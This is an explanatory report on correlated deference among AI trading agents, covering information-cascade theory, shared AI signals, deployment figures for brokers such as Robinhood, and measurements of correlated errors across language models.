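# Correlated deference: what happens when many AI agents follow the same trusted signals

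## Three ways many agents come to follow the same signal

Correlated deference occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same trusted source, or on one another, instead of on their own evidence. Their decisions then tend to be right or wrong at the same time. Researchers first studied the problem in people, especially investors. It now also applies to AI agents, which are systems that make decisions and act on them with little human input. The agents in this report are usually built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Some of these agents already trade shares with real money.

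Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, simulated a bad case in which 400 trading agents hold the same company's stock and all receive the same false headline about it. Each agent sells its whole holding in a single order, the orders arrive almost at once, and the price crashes in every run. The simulated agents copied the decisions of three real models, made by OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, which had all sold everything when Wang and Saxena tested them.

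The four hundred sell orders looked like four hundred judgements that the company was in trouble, but they all rested on one false line of text. Three terms help to distinguish judgements from evidence. A private signal is evidence that only one agent holds, such as delivery records that the agent's owner has uploaded. A common signal is evidence that many agents receive and use, such as a headline or a credit rating. Deference means giving weight to a source, or to other agents' choices, in place of one's own evidence. It is often sensible, since a good rating service usually knows more about a bank than any one of its readers does.

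### How agents come to agree

Agents may read the same outside source. Suppose two hundred agents subscribe to one rating service, and the service downgrades a bank by mistake. All two hundred sell the bank's bonds that afternoon, though none has information about the others.

Agents may also see one another's outputs. On a platform that publishes every account's trades, an agent with a good record buys a small mining stock, and a dozen others buy because it did. The next agent sees thirteen purchases and buys too, although its own reading of the company's accounts was unfavourable.

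Agents may also share a model or a decision rule. For example, two agents that use the same language model could read different documents about a company and both mistake a one-off tax credit for lasting profit. A thousand agents with the same instruction to halve their holdings after a 15% loss could all sell in the same week without reading any news.

Earlier work makes similar but slightly different distinctions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, separate "monoculture collapse", where agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, from "conformity bias", where agents reinforce one another's errors. They consider agents that a single organisation controls, which is a much easier setting than a market. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, models AI agents that manage money for ordinary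 clients and lists three channels of correlation: shared data and risk models, shared language models, and automated rules that fire at the same time. Kohli's agents never observe one another's choices directly, but they affect one another through prices. When some agents sell, the price falls, and the others' rules react to the new price.

Following a price combines reading a common source with watching other agents, because every agent sees the price and other traders' choices produce it. An agent that sells because the price is falling is partly copying whoever sold earlier.

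All three can look the same in an exchange's records, which show who sold, how much and when. Each would appear as a burst of similar orders. Timing offers some evidence, since copying requires one agent to act first, but agents that check the market every few minutes can copy so quickly that the sequence is hard to make out. Getting a firmer answer requires an experiment. Researchers can give half the agents a different news feed, hide the other agents' trades, or swap the model, and then check whether the agents still agree.

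A remedy for one kind of dependence may do nothing for another, so it helps to know which kind is present. A second, independent news source protects against a false headline but does little for agents that copy their neighbours. Those agents would do better to commit to a decision before seeing anyone else's. Using different models addresses a shared blind spot, while a shared selling rule calls for different thresholds. Models from three developers all sold on the false headline, so spreading the agents across those three would have changed nothing.

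Kohli's simulations suggest the same conclusion. Spreading clients across more model providers left the worst agent-driven market falls about as large as before (a change of +0.2%), while a package of measures aimed at the automated rules cut them by 63%. Provider concentration still did harm in the same model. It led agents to crowd into the same individual stocks, and it made the damage from one compromised provider about 5.7 times as large as in a diversified market. These results come from one simulated market, and the sizes of the effects depend on its assumptions.

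### When agreement is sound

Agreement alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. If a drug company's main trial has failed and a reliable news service reports it, every agent that holds the shares should lower its estimate of their value. If four hundred agents do so within a minute, they are doing what a market needs by getting accurate news into the price.

The problem is that agents' agreement may rest on little evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 400 agents uses its own private signal and judges a stock correctly 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. That is a poor record for one agent, but the majority of the 400 will be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases, because so many agents rarely make independent errors on the same case.

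Now a rating service appears that is right 90% of the time, and all 400 agents switch to it. Each agent's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, so none has a reason of its own to switch back. But the majority is now wrong one time in ten, and when it is wrong, all 400 agents are wrong together. Real private signals overlap, so the majority in a real group would start out wrong more often than once in 10,000, but switching can still raise its error rate. No agent made a mistake in switching, so telling each agent to be more careful about its own accuracy would not solve the problem.

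The useful question about any agreement is how much independent evidence it contains. One measure of this is the effective number of independent agents, which is the number of fully independent agents whose average would be as reliable as the correlated group's. Kohli estimates this number at about 2.0 for the views of AI wealth-management agents, however many clients the agents serve. The estimate depends partly on how concentrated the model providers are, and the concentration figure has problems, which are discussed below.

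Four more terms describe what dependence can look like at the level of the group:

- Herding is a convergence of choices that comes from seeing what others chose.
- An information cascade is the extreme form of herding, in which each new agent copies earlier choices whatever its private signal, so that its own choice adds no information.
- Monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same model, or on models that err alike.
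- A flash crash is a steep fall in price within minutes that mostly reverses soon after, like the one of 2010 that, as Wang and Saxena note, briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars.

Herding and crashes don't always occur together. The simulated agents that sold on the false headline didn't need to watch one another to cause a crash, and agents in a cascade can settle on a wrong price without causing one.

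### How many agents are trading

The most widely quoted deployment figure comes from the American retail broker Robinhood. In May 2026 the company began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets authorised agents use outside data and services. According to The Information, customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July. On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced that over 150,000 customers had opened one, based on its own count.

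In the same announcement, Robinhood says that agents "use Robinhood's tools" almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per customer. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described this as agents "transacting" on the platform, but a tool call can be a price check or a look at the portfolio, so the figure is not a count of trades.

Agentic accounts are a tiny part of Robinhood's business. Roberts reports that Robinhood has roughly 29 million customers, so about one in 190 had opened an agentic account. On the company's earnings call in late October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said these accounts held more than $250 million, out of nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, according to the Chinese-language transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06% of the platform's assets, or roughly $1,700 per account. Four hundred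 average accounts would hold well under a million dollars, too little to have much effect on trading in a large company's shares. It might affect a thinly traded stock, and Wang and Saxena think a group of compromised agents could do harm in such low-liquidity stocks.

These accounts could soon be a poor measure of the total. In September Robinhood also announced agents that live inside its app and need no technical set-up. Roberts reported that all the broker's customers would have access that week, while Robinhood promised the product "soon" to eligible customers in the United States. By the October call, Tenev described trading through agents in the app as available. Other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, let customers connect their own agents. Counts of agentic accounts also miss the many people who take advice from a chatbot and then place the order by hand. Kohli cites a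 March 2026 survey by Investing.com in which 62% of 938 American investors reported using AI tools for investment decisions.

The similarities among the new Robinhood agents matter as much as their number, and the product allows every kind of dependence described above. By default, the agents have access to the same dozens of market data sources. Customers can add paid apps, several of which report on what other people are doing. Nasdaq's app covers investor sentiment and positioning, Quiver Quantitative's tracks trading by members of Congress, and Narravance's picks out stocks gaining attention on social media. In the demonstration Roberts saw, customers could choose from only three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The cheaper OpenAI model is free until the end of the year, which will presumably draw people towards it.

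By default, customers must approve each trade by hand, which adds some friction, though they can turn this setting off. The agents also may not act alike, because customers give them different instructions and amounts of money.

### How concentrated the model providers are

The web-analytics company Statcounter tracks each chatbot's share of referrals to websites, meaning visits that reach a site from a chatbot (*ChatGPT falls to all-time low*, 2026). By that measure, ChatGPT had 76.85% in April 2026, down from 84.21% a year earlier. Kohli cites Statcounter for the claim that a single provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot usage in September 2026, but Statcounter doesn't measure usage. A chatbot that sends out many links will score higher than an equally popular one that sends few, and xAI's chatbot Grok is missing from the data because its referrals can't be identified.

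Shares of web visits are different. The data company Similarweb estimates that in October ChatGPT received 56.6% of visits to the seven largest chatbots, Google's Gemini 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude 11.7%, according to a summary by the marketing firm Momentic, *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026).

Using the Similarweb market shares instead of the Statcounter data raises Kohli's estimate of independent investors only from 2.0 to roughly 2.4. Kohli measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which equals 1 when one provider has the whole market. The index is 0.66 with the Statcounter data and about 0.40 with the Similarweb shares. The estimate depends more on Kohli's assumption that nearly half of the variation in the models' views is common to all providers than it does on the market shares. Because of that assumption,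 the formula yields only 3.5 independent investors even with no concentration at all.

Businesses that build products on these models form a separate market, and estimates of its concentration also conflict. Kohli cites Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, for the finding that three providers took 88% of corporate spending, and derives a concentration index of about 0.28. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by another venture firm, a16z, puts OpenAI alone at about 56% of spending. A 56% share alone would put the index above 0.31, so the two estimates can't both describe the same market. In both, a few companies take most of the money.

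Surveys of financial firms give more direct evidence of reliance on the same model providers. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. These are not market shares, since a firm can use several providers, which may make it less exposed to any one of them. The survey also found that 63% of industry respondents ran internal workflows built on outside models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three model providers accounted for 44% of all those firms reported. At that time, foundation models, the broad class that includes language models, made up only 17% of AI uses in British finance, so the figure is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. The Bank planned a new edition of the survey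 for 2026.

None of these figures shows how many different models are behind trading agents, which is the figure we need. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, lists dependence on outside providers and correlations in markets among the AI risks that are particularly hard to monitor, partly because data are limited.

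## Theory: when agents stop using their own information

Two economics papers from 1992 explain how sensible decision-makers can end up ignoring good evidence. Both are about people, but the argument applies to any agents that choose one after another, see earlier choices and want to be right.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines a hundred diners who arrive one at a time at two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each diner also has a private signal about which is better. The signals are equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 favour B. The one diner whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner infers that signal, which cancels out her own, so she relies on the 51% odds and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her signal, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and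 faces the same problem she did. All hundred eat at A, although their combined evidence makes it almost certain that B is better.

If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third would have seen one diner choose each restaurant and used her own signal to choose B. Everyone after her would have gone to B too. The second diner is no worse off for following the first, but the diners after her can't use her evidence. Banerjee calls this harm a "herd externality".

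Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) called this pattern an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They showed that a cascade never ends without outside news. A copied choice adds no information, so the next agent draws the same conclusion from the record and makes the same choice.

### A worked example

*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), contains the simplest version of the model. Suppose AI agents decide in turn whether to buy a stock, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent has one private signal that is right 70% of the time, and the agents' errors are independent. Each sees what earlier agents did but not why. An agent that finds both options equally attractive follows its own signal.

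Because all the signals are equally strong, a good one and a bad one cancel, and only the difference between the two counts matters. If good signals lead by d, and each signal is right with probability p, the chance that the stock is good is p^d / (p^d + (1−p)^d). With p at 70%, that gives 70% for a lead of one, 84.5% for a lead of two and 92.7% for a lead of three. Here is one possible run:

| Agent | Private signal | Lead of good signals before it chooses | Its belief that the stock is good | Choice |
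|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 0 | 70% | buys |
| 2 | bad | 1 | 50% | passes, following its own signal |
| 3 | good | 0 | 70% | buys |
| 4 | good | 1 | 84.5% | buys |
| 5 | bad | 2 | 70% | buys, against its own signal |
| 6 | bad | 2 | 70% | buys, against its own signal |

Up to the fourth agent, each choice reveals the signal behind it. The fifth agent's bad signal can't outweigh a lead of two, so the agent would buy whichever signal it had received. The sixth agent knows this and doesn't count the fifth purchase as evidence. It still faces a lead of two, and so will every agent after it.

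Taking the agents in pairs shows how often this goes wrong. If a pair's signals are opposite, they cancel out, and the next pair starts in the same position as the first. This happens with probability 2p(1−p), or 42%. A pair with matching signals starts a cascade. Both signals are right with probability p², or 49%, and both are wrong with probability (1−p)², or 9%. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore (1−p)² / (p² + (1−p)²), which is 9/58, or about 15.5%.

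Each pair of agents has a 58% chance of starting a cascade, so on average about 3.4 agents choose before one begins. The chance that ten agents choose without starting a cascade is 1.3%. With a thousand agents, roughly 997 of their signals typically go unused.

Suppose instead that agents with the same 70% signals vote without seeing one another's votes. The majority is wrong about 8% of the time with eleven agents, 12.6% with seven, and 16.3% with five. A thousand agents choosing in sequence are therefore about as reliable as five voting in secret.

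The outcome also depends on the order of the signals. If two good signals are followed by two bad ones, every later agent buys. If the same four signals arrive with the bad ones first, every later agent passes.

The 15.5% figure depends on what agents do when they are indifferent. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues had them flip a coin. The second agent may then buy despite a bad signal, and the third can't tell whether that purchase reflects a good signal or a coin flip. Some cascades therefore rest on only one agent's signal, and the share of wrong cascades rises to 24.7%.

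### Why cascades break easily

Suppose a cascade that began with two good signals has led to a thousand purchases. A regulator then publishes an unfavourable finding that, like a private signal, is right 70% of the time. The agents know that the thousand purchases reflect only two signals, and the finding cancels one of them. The next agent with a bad signal is now indifferent between buying and passing, so it follows its own signal and passes.

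A cascade does not get harder to break as more agents join it. Under most other explanations of conformity, each new follower does make the pattern harder to break, whether agents conform because dissenters are punished or because a product works better when more people use it.

A cascade can end without reversing. If the next agent gets a good signal, it buys, the lead returns to two and the cascade resumes. With 70% signals, one contrary disclosure eventually reverses a wrong cascade about 59% of the time and a right one about 5% of the time. Wrong cascades reverse more often because the disclosure leads agents to act on their own signals again, and most of those signals are correct.

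Repeated disclosures are much more effective. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated their effect for 1,000 agents whose private signals are right 75% of the time, using their coin-flip rule. With no public information, the group ended up in the right cascade 81% of the time. An average of one disclosure per 1,000 agents raised this to 86%, and an average of ten to 98%. But they found that a weak public signal released before anyone has chosen can leave some agents worse off, because it makes early choices less informative.

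A trusted agent that moves first can do similar damage, even if it is only slightly more accurate than the others. Suppose the first agent's signals are right 71% of the time, everyone else's are right 70% of the time, and everyone knows this. The second agent then defers to the first regardless of its own signal, and so do all the rest. The cascade begins after one choice and is right 71% of the time, compared with 84.5% when all the agents' signals are right 70% of the time.

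Moving the better-informed agent to second place avoids the instant cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. When agents can choose when to act, however, the well-informed ones tend to move first because they gain least from waiting. In a 1997 model by Zhang that the survey describes, everyone waits until the agent with the most accurate signal acts, and then all the others follow at once. To an outside observer, this would look like sudden agreement among many agents, but it would rest on one agent's evidence.

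### What prevents or weakens a cascade

Very strong private evidence can stop a wrong cascade from becoming permanent. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that agents can herd permanently on the wrong choice if and only if there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be. In the worked example, no signal is right more than 70% of the time, so a lead of two choices outweighs any private signal. If there is no limit, someone eventually receives evidence strong enough to override any number of earlier choices. Later agents see that agent break from the herd, infer that its evidence was very strong, and adjust.

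Even with this protection, the expected wait for the group to settle on the right choice can be infinite if very strong signals are rare enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that no one could tell from data whether decisive signals are extremely rare or don't exist. The result also assumes that the agents want the same thing. Smith and Sørensen show that when agents have different goals, as customers' trading agents often do, learning can stall even though they keep using their own evidence. This happens because outsiders can no longer tell whether a choice reflects the evidence or the goal.

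Cascades also depend on choices being too coarse to show exactly what each agent believes. If each agent announced exactly how likely it thought the stock was to be good, the announcements would reveal the agents' signals and no cascade could form. In trading, order size could partly reveal an agent's signal, since a confident agent can buy 500 shares and a doubtful one 50.

Giving agents even a few more options can make a wrong herd less likely. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) derives an upper limit on the chance of a wrong herd. If no private signal can make an agent more than 95% sure, the limit is about 5% with two options and about 1% with four evenly spaced ones.

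But extra options don't always reveal more. Agents can settle on an attractive middle option before their choices have revealed much. An upper limit on what agents can choose also hides information. In one of the survey's examples, agents can report any number up to three-quarters, and all those with beliefs above that level report the same number. A limit on position size would have a similar effect, because a fairly confident agent and a nearly certain one would both buy the maximum. In Banerjee's main model, the options are continuous, but agents still herd because only the exactly right option pays anything, so they have no reason to adjust their choices slightly toward their own information.

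Another remedy is to let agents see the evidence behind earlier choices. In the table, the fifth and sixth agents bought despite their bad signals. If those signals had been visible, the seventh agent would have known that good and bad signals were tied at three each. With enough agents, the pooled evidence makes the right answer almost certain. But trading agents have a reason not to publish their evidence, since others could profit from it.

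Banerjee's alternative is to keep the first few agents from seeing one another's choices, so that each has to use its own signal and later agents see a record of independent judgements. With signals that are right 70% of the time, having the first eleven agents choose blind would cut the chance of a wrong cascade from 15.5% to about 5%. The drawback is that those eleven can't learn from each other.

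### How prices change the argument

In the examples so far, every buyer pays the same price, but in a market, earlier purchases raise the price. Avery and Zemsky (1998) study this effect in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. In their model, a dealer sees every past trade and sets the price at the value those trades imply.

Suppose the stock will be worth $1 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. After two purchases based on 70% signals, the price is about 85 cents, ignoring the dealer's spread between buying and selling prices. An agent with a bad signal then values the stock at 70 cents and sells, while an agent with a good signal values it at 93 cents and buys. Because each agent still acts on its own signal, the dealer learns from each trade and no cascade begins.

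This is a strong objection to applying the 1992 models directly to stock trading, but it holds only if the dealer can interpret the trades. Avery and Zemsky found that herding can return when the dealer is unsure whether any important news has arrived, because informed traders then revise their views faster than the price moves. If the market is also unsure how well-informed the traders are, herding can push prices well away from the stock's value for a time. A similar problem could arise in a market where nobody knows how many of the buyers run on the same model.

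Prices also protect only decisions that have a price. An agent choosing which news feed to trust or which trader to copy usually pays no more for a popular option than for an unpopular one.

### Counting copies as evidence

Agents in the 1992 models recognise when earlier agents were copying others, and don't count those choices as new evidence. After a hundred diners in a row choose restaurant A, a rational observer infers at most two signals in its favour. Eyster and Rabin studied a simpler observer, who assumes that each earlier agent acted only on its own evidence and therefore infers a hundred signals.

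In the main model, agents announce their exact beliefs and sometimes receive very strong signals, so rational agents would always learn the truth eventually, but naive agents may not. The second agent's belief already includes the first agent's signal, so a naive third agent, who treats the two beliefs as independent, counts the first signal twice. The fourth agent counts it four times, the fifth eight times and the tenth 256 times, while each agent counts its own signal only once. If the first few signals are misleading, even a long run of good evidence may never correct the error.

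Eyster and Rabin simulated this for one set of signals. By the tenth agent, naive agents gave the truth a probability of 5% or less in about 11% of cases, compared with 0.2% for rational agents. Rational agents can herd on a wrong answer, but they can only rarely become sure of it. If two possibilities start out equally likely, a rational agent has at most about a 1% chance of becoming 99% sure of the wrong one. Naive agents have no such limit, and they can do worse than if they had never seen others' choices.

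Double counting also makes a cascade much harder to break. In the stock example, a rational agent that has seen ten purchases in a row, but has not yet looked at its own signal, is 84.5% sure that the stock is good, while a naive agent is 99.98% sure. A contrary disclosure that is right 70% of the time would end a rational cascade, but it leaves the naive agent 99.95% sure, so that agent keeps buying.

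Mild scepticism is not enough to avoid the error. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) cite later work by Eyster and Rabin showing that rational agents should imitate only to a limited degree in almost all settings, and should often act against some of the behaviour they see. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin doubt that people can fully discount the repetition when all their neighbours choose the same stock.

A related model covers agents that talk repeatedly instead of choosing once. Each agent starts with its own estimate, then keeps replacing it with a weighted average of the estimates it hears. Any consensus the group reaches is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and an agent's weight in it measures its influence. Golub and Jackson (2010) proved in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that when the starting estimates are independent and right on average, the consensus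 of a growing network approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero.

Independent errors cancel out only if no single error keeps a large weight as the network grows. If one source always has 20% of the influence and its estimate is 10 points too high, it raises the consensus by 2 points, whether the network has a hundred agents or a million.

A source that gets little weight in each round can still determine what everyone ends up believing. Suppose that in each round every agent gives 10% of the weight to a rating service, whose opinion stays fixed, and 90% to the group's average. The gap between the group's average and the service's opinion shrinks by a tenth each round, so less than a tenth of it is left after 22 rounds. The agents eventually converge on the service's opinion. They would not converge on it fully if they kept going back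 to their own evidence.

### When some agents share one AI signal

The classic cascade models give every agent separate evidence. In Yiqun Wang's *AI in Information Cascades* (2026), agents still choose in turn between two options, but some of them, the AI users, all see the same AI forecast and have no other private evidence. The rest are independent, and each has its own signal. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not which kind of agent made them.

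Sharing a signal has two opposing effects. AI users tend to make the same choice, so long runs of agreement become more likely. Wang calls this the echo-herding effect. But later agents know that a run may be one forecast repeated many times, so they give it less weight and may keep using their own evidence longer. This is the echo-discount effect. Which effect is stronger depends on how accurate the AI is and, in some cases, on how many agents use it.

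Suppose first that the AI is less accurate than the independent agents, say 60% against 70%, and that the first agent buys. An AI user with a bad signal knows that another AI user would have had the same signal and passed, so the first buyer must be an independent agent with a good signal. That signal is stronger than the AI's, so this AI user buys too. An AI user with a good signal also buys. AI users therefore copy the first choice whatever the AI forecast, and the forecast never becomes public. Independent agents can't fully tell which choices are copies and which reflect real evidence.

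If more than half the agents use this weak AI, wrong cascades become more common than with no AI. At lower levels of use, the effect depends on how agents break ties. If indifferent agents follow their own signals, any use of the AI makes wrong cascades more common. If they flip coins, a small amount of use makes wrong cascades less common, because the first agent may have relied on the weak AI, so the second is no longer indifferent and follows its own signal instead of flipping a coin. This benefit seems to depend too much on the tie-breaking assumption to count on in practice.

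When the AI is more accurate than the independent agents, one purchase is enough to make all later independent agents buy. The buyer may have used the better AI signal, and that chance makes the purchase stronger evidence than an independent agent's own signal. Only an AI user can break the run. If the AI signal is unfavorable, the first AI user to arrive declines to buy, perhaps after dozens of purchases, and this refusal reveals the AI's forecast.

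The outcome then depends on whether the AI signal is stronger than two independent signals combined. If each independent signal is right 70% of the time, the AI must be right more than 84.5% of the time. Above this level, the revealed forecast outweighs the first buyer's good signal and the next agent's own signal together, so everyone follows the AI. The group is then wrong exactly as often as the AI is, and the independent evidence makes no difference. Even if only 10% of agents use the AI, its signal eventually determines every agent's choice, and wider use only makes this happen sooner.

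When the AI's accuracy is below 84.5%, independent agents go back to using their own signals once the forecast is public, and can sometimes overrule it. Wang finds that a more accurate AI can therefore make the group more likely to be wrong. When agents' own signals are 70% accurate and 10% of agents use the AI, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps from about 11.7% to 15.5% as the AI's accuracy crosses the threshold. It doesn't fall back to 11.7% until the AI is about 88% accurate.

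The group recovers from a wrong AI forecast about a third of the time just below the threshold, and never just above it. The AI has barely improved, so almost nothing offsets the loss. A smaller jump, of 2.9 percentage points, occurs at a lower level of accuracy, and the AI has to improve by another 4.7 points to make up for it. The jumps happen because cascades start after a whole number of choices, so a tiny gain in AI accuracy can reduce the number needed, and the group then loses all the evidence in a choice.

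Agents stop using their own information at a lower level of AI accuracy when everyone can see the AI's answer. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models social-media users who judge whether a news story is true. Each user has a private impression and can see earlier users' judgements, along with an AI label that is the same for everyone. If the AI is at least as accurate as one person's impression, the first user follows it and so does everyone else, so their public judgements never reveal their private impressions.

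Suppose private impressions are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 75% of the time. The whole crowd follows the AI and is wrong 25% of the time, compared with 15.5% in the worked example with no AI. The AI would have to be right 84.5% of the time to match that result. The shared rating service in the previous section has the same problem.

Real people follow the rule less strictly. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment in which people judged news stories with the help of an AI that was more accurate than they were. The average person gave the AI less weight than their own impression, but as much as the judgements of three to six other people combined. Most people would never start a cascade based on the AI's judgement alone, though a minority relied on it enough to do so.

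### Which assumptions fit AI agents

The assumption that agents choose in turn and see earlier choices fits a platform that publishes every account's trades. It fits a broker's customers less well, because their agents mostly see prices. It doesn't fit the agents that all sold on one false headline. Their situation is closer to the model by Lu and colleagues, except that they didn't choose in turn.

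Of the standard model's assumptions, independent private signals probably fit AI agents worst, since agents often share models and data. If the errors of two 70%-accurate agents had a correlation of 0.5, the two would be wrong in 24.7% of the cases where they agreed, instead of 15.5%. A cascade that began with their agreement would therefore be more likely to be wrong than the standard model implies. Wang's model allows for shared signals, but only in the extreme case where AI users have identical evidence and no private evidence. Wang leaves imperfect correlation among AI users to future work.

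Few agents are likely to have the very strong private evidence that breaks wrong herds. Most read public documents that thousands of others can read. An agent whose owner has uploaded internal sales records might break a wrong herd if it acts early enough or has enough money for others to notice.

It is less clear how AI agents reason about one another. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) includes a theorem that language-model agents eventually herd, whatever their private observations. The theorem assumes the agents are Bayesian, meaning they update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that instead count every purchase as fresh evidence would be closer to Eyster and Rabin's naive herders, and their agreement would be harder to break. Only experiments can settle which description is better. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*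 (2026) reports one in which later agents see popularity counts produced by earlier agents' recommendations.

Trading agents can also change their minds, while agents in the basic models choose only once. A steady flow of new evidence should help them correct mistakes, but it may not be enough if they double count. Eyster and Rabin consider three naive agents who take turns forever and receive a new private signal each time. Any of them would learn the truth alone, but together they can become convinced of the wrong answer.

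Finally, an agent's reward in these models depends only on whether its own choice is right. In a market, other agents' sales also reduce the value of what an agent holds, so it may sell because it expects them to sell, even if it thinks the company is sound. Bikhchandani and colleagues leave this interaction out of their survey. Cascade theory can explain why many agents come to share a mistaken view of a stock, but not how far the price then falls, which depends on how much they sell, how quickly, and who is willing to buy.

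## Measurement: how many independent judgements remain

A group can lose most of its independent evidence even when each agent gives a common source only part of the weight.

### What a common source does to a group

Suppose 1,000 agents each estimate the value of a share. Each agent's estimate is right on average, has an error variance (average squared error) of 1, and errs independently of the others. A research service then publishes an equally noisy, independent estimate. An agent that averages its own estimate with the published one reduces its error variance to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and no other weighting would do better.

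The group's average gets much worse. The agents' own errors almost cancel out, but every agent's estimate now contains half of the service's error, which doesn't cancel. The average has an error variance of 0.25/1,000 + 0.25, or about 0.25. It is now about as accurate as the average of four independent estimates, down from 1,000 before the service existed.

A much better service helps the group surprisingly little. If its estimate is nine times as precise as an agent's own, with an error variance of 1/9, each agent does best to give it a weight of 0.9. Each agent's error variance then falls from 1 to 0.1, but the group's average is only as accurate as the average of about 11 of the original estimates.

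The group's average would be most accurate if every agent gave the precise service a weight of about 0.9%, counting it as nine extra agents. But each agent's own estimate would then have roughly ten times the error variance it could have had. Even mild deference makes the group's average much less accurate. If every agent gives the equally noisy service a weight of only 10%, the average is worth about 93 independent estimates instead of 1,000.

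### The general formulas

For N agents whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the variance of the group's average is:

(1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, while the second stays the same. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, call the second term a risk floor. Dividing σ² by the whole expression gives the effective number of independent agents:

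N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

The effective number of independent judgements can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between agents' judgements, however many agents there are. The ceiling is 10 when ρ is 0.1, 2.5 when it is 0.4, and about 1.4 when it is 0.7.

The formula gives the number of independent agents, each as accurate as the group's current members, whose average would be as accurate as the group's. In the first example, the blended estimates correlate at 0.5, so 1,000 of them are worth about two independent ones. Each blended estimate is as accurate as the average of two original estimates, so the group is worth about four original estimates, as stated above. With the more precise service, the effective number is only 1.1, but the group's average is more accurate than in the first example. A group with a low effective number can therefore be accurate, but adding agents won't help much.

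Correlation also leaves out any error that is the same on every question. If all the agents overvalue every share by 10%, ρ can still be zero, but adding more agents will not remove the error.

### Copies of one model

Running many copies of one model adds very little information. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. That effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 when the number of copies varied from 5 to 40. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone.

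The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Models trained on text that repeats those misconceptions may share more errors on this test than on others, as Begin and colleagues acknowledge.

Estimating quantities is closer to valuing a share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, so thirty answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

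Copies of the same model shared errors without influencing one another. On any given question, their answers scattered almost independently around the model's typical answer, but that typical answer was often far from the truth. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, though this tendency explained only about 17% of the shared error.

### Different models

Using different models helps, but it yields fewer independent judgements than there are models. In the same estimation study, errors from two different models correlated at 0.59, and thirty answers with that correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 among four small models from different developers.

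*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's, with 349 models, and Stanford's Helm, with 71. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on Helm. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

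Two models can agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict and still be independent, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) proposes a measure that allows for this. Tempting answers are unlikely to explain every case, though. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

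The effective number of judges depends on how often models are wrong on the same questions, whether or not their wrong answers match. Guneet Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven developers in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

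All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

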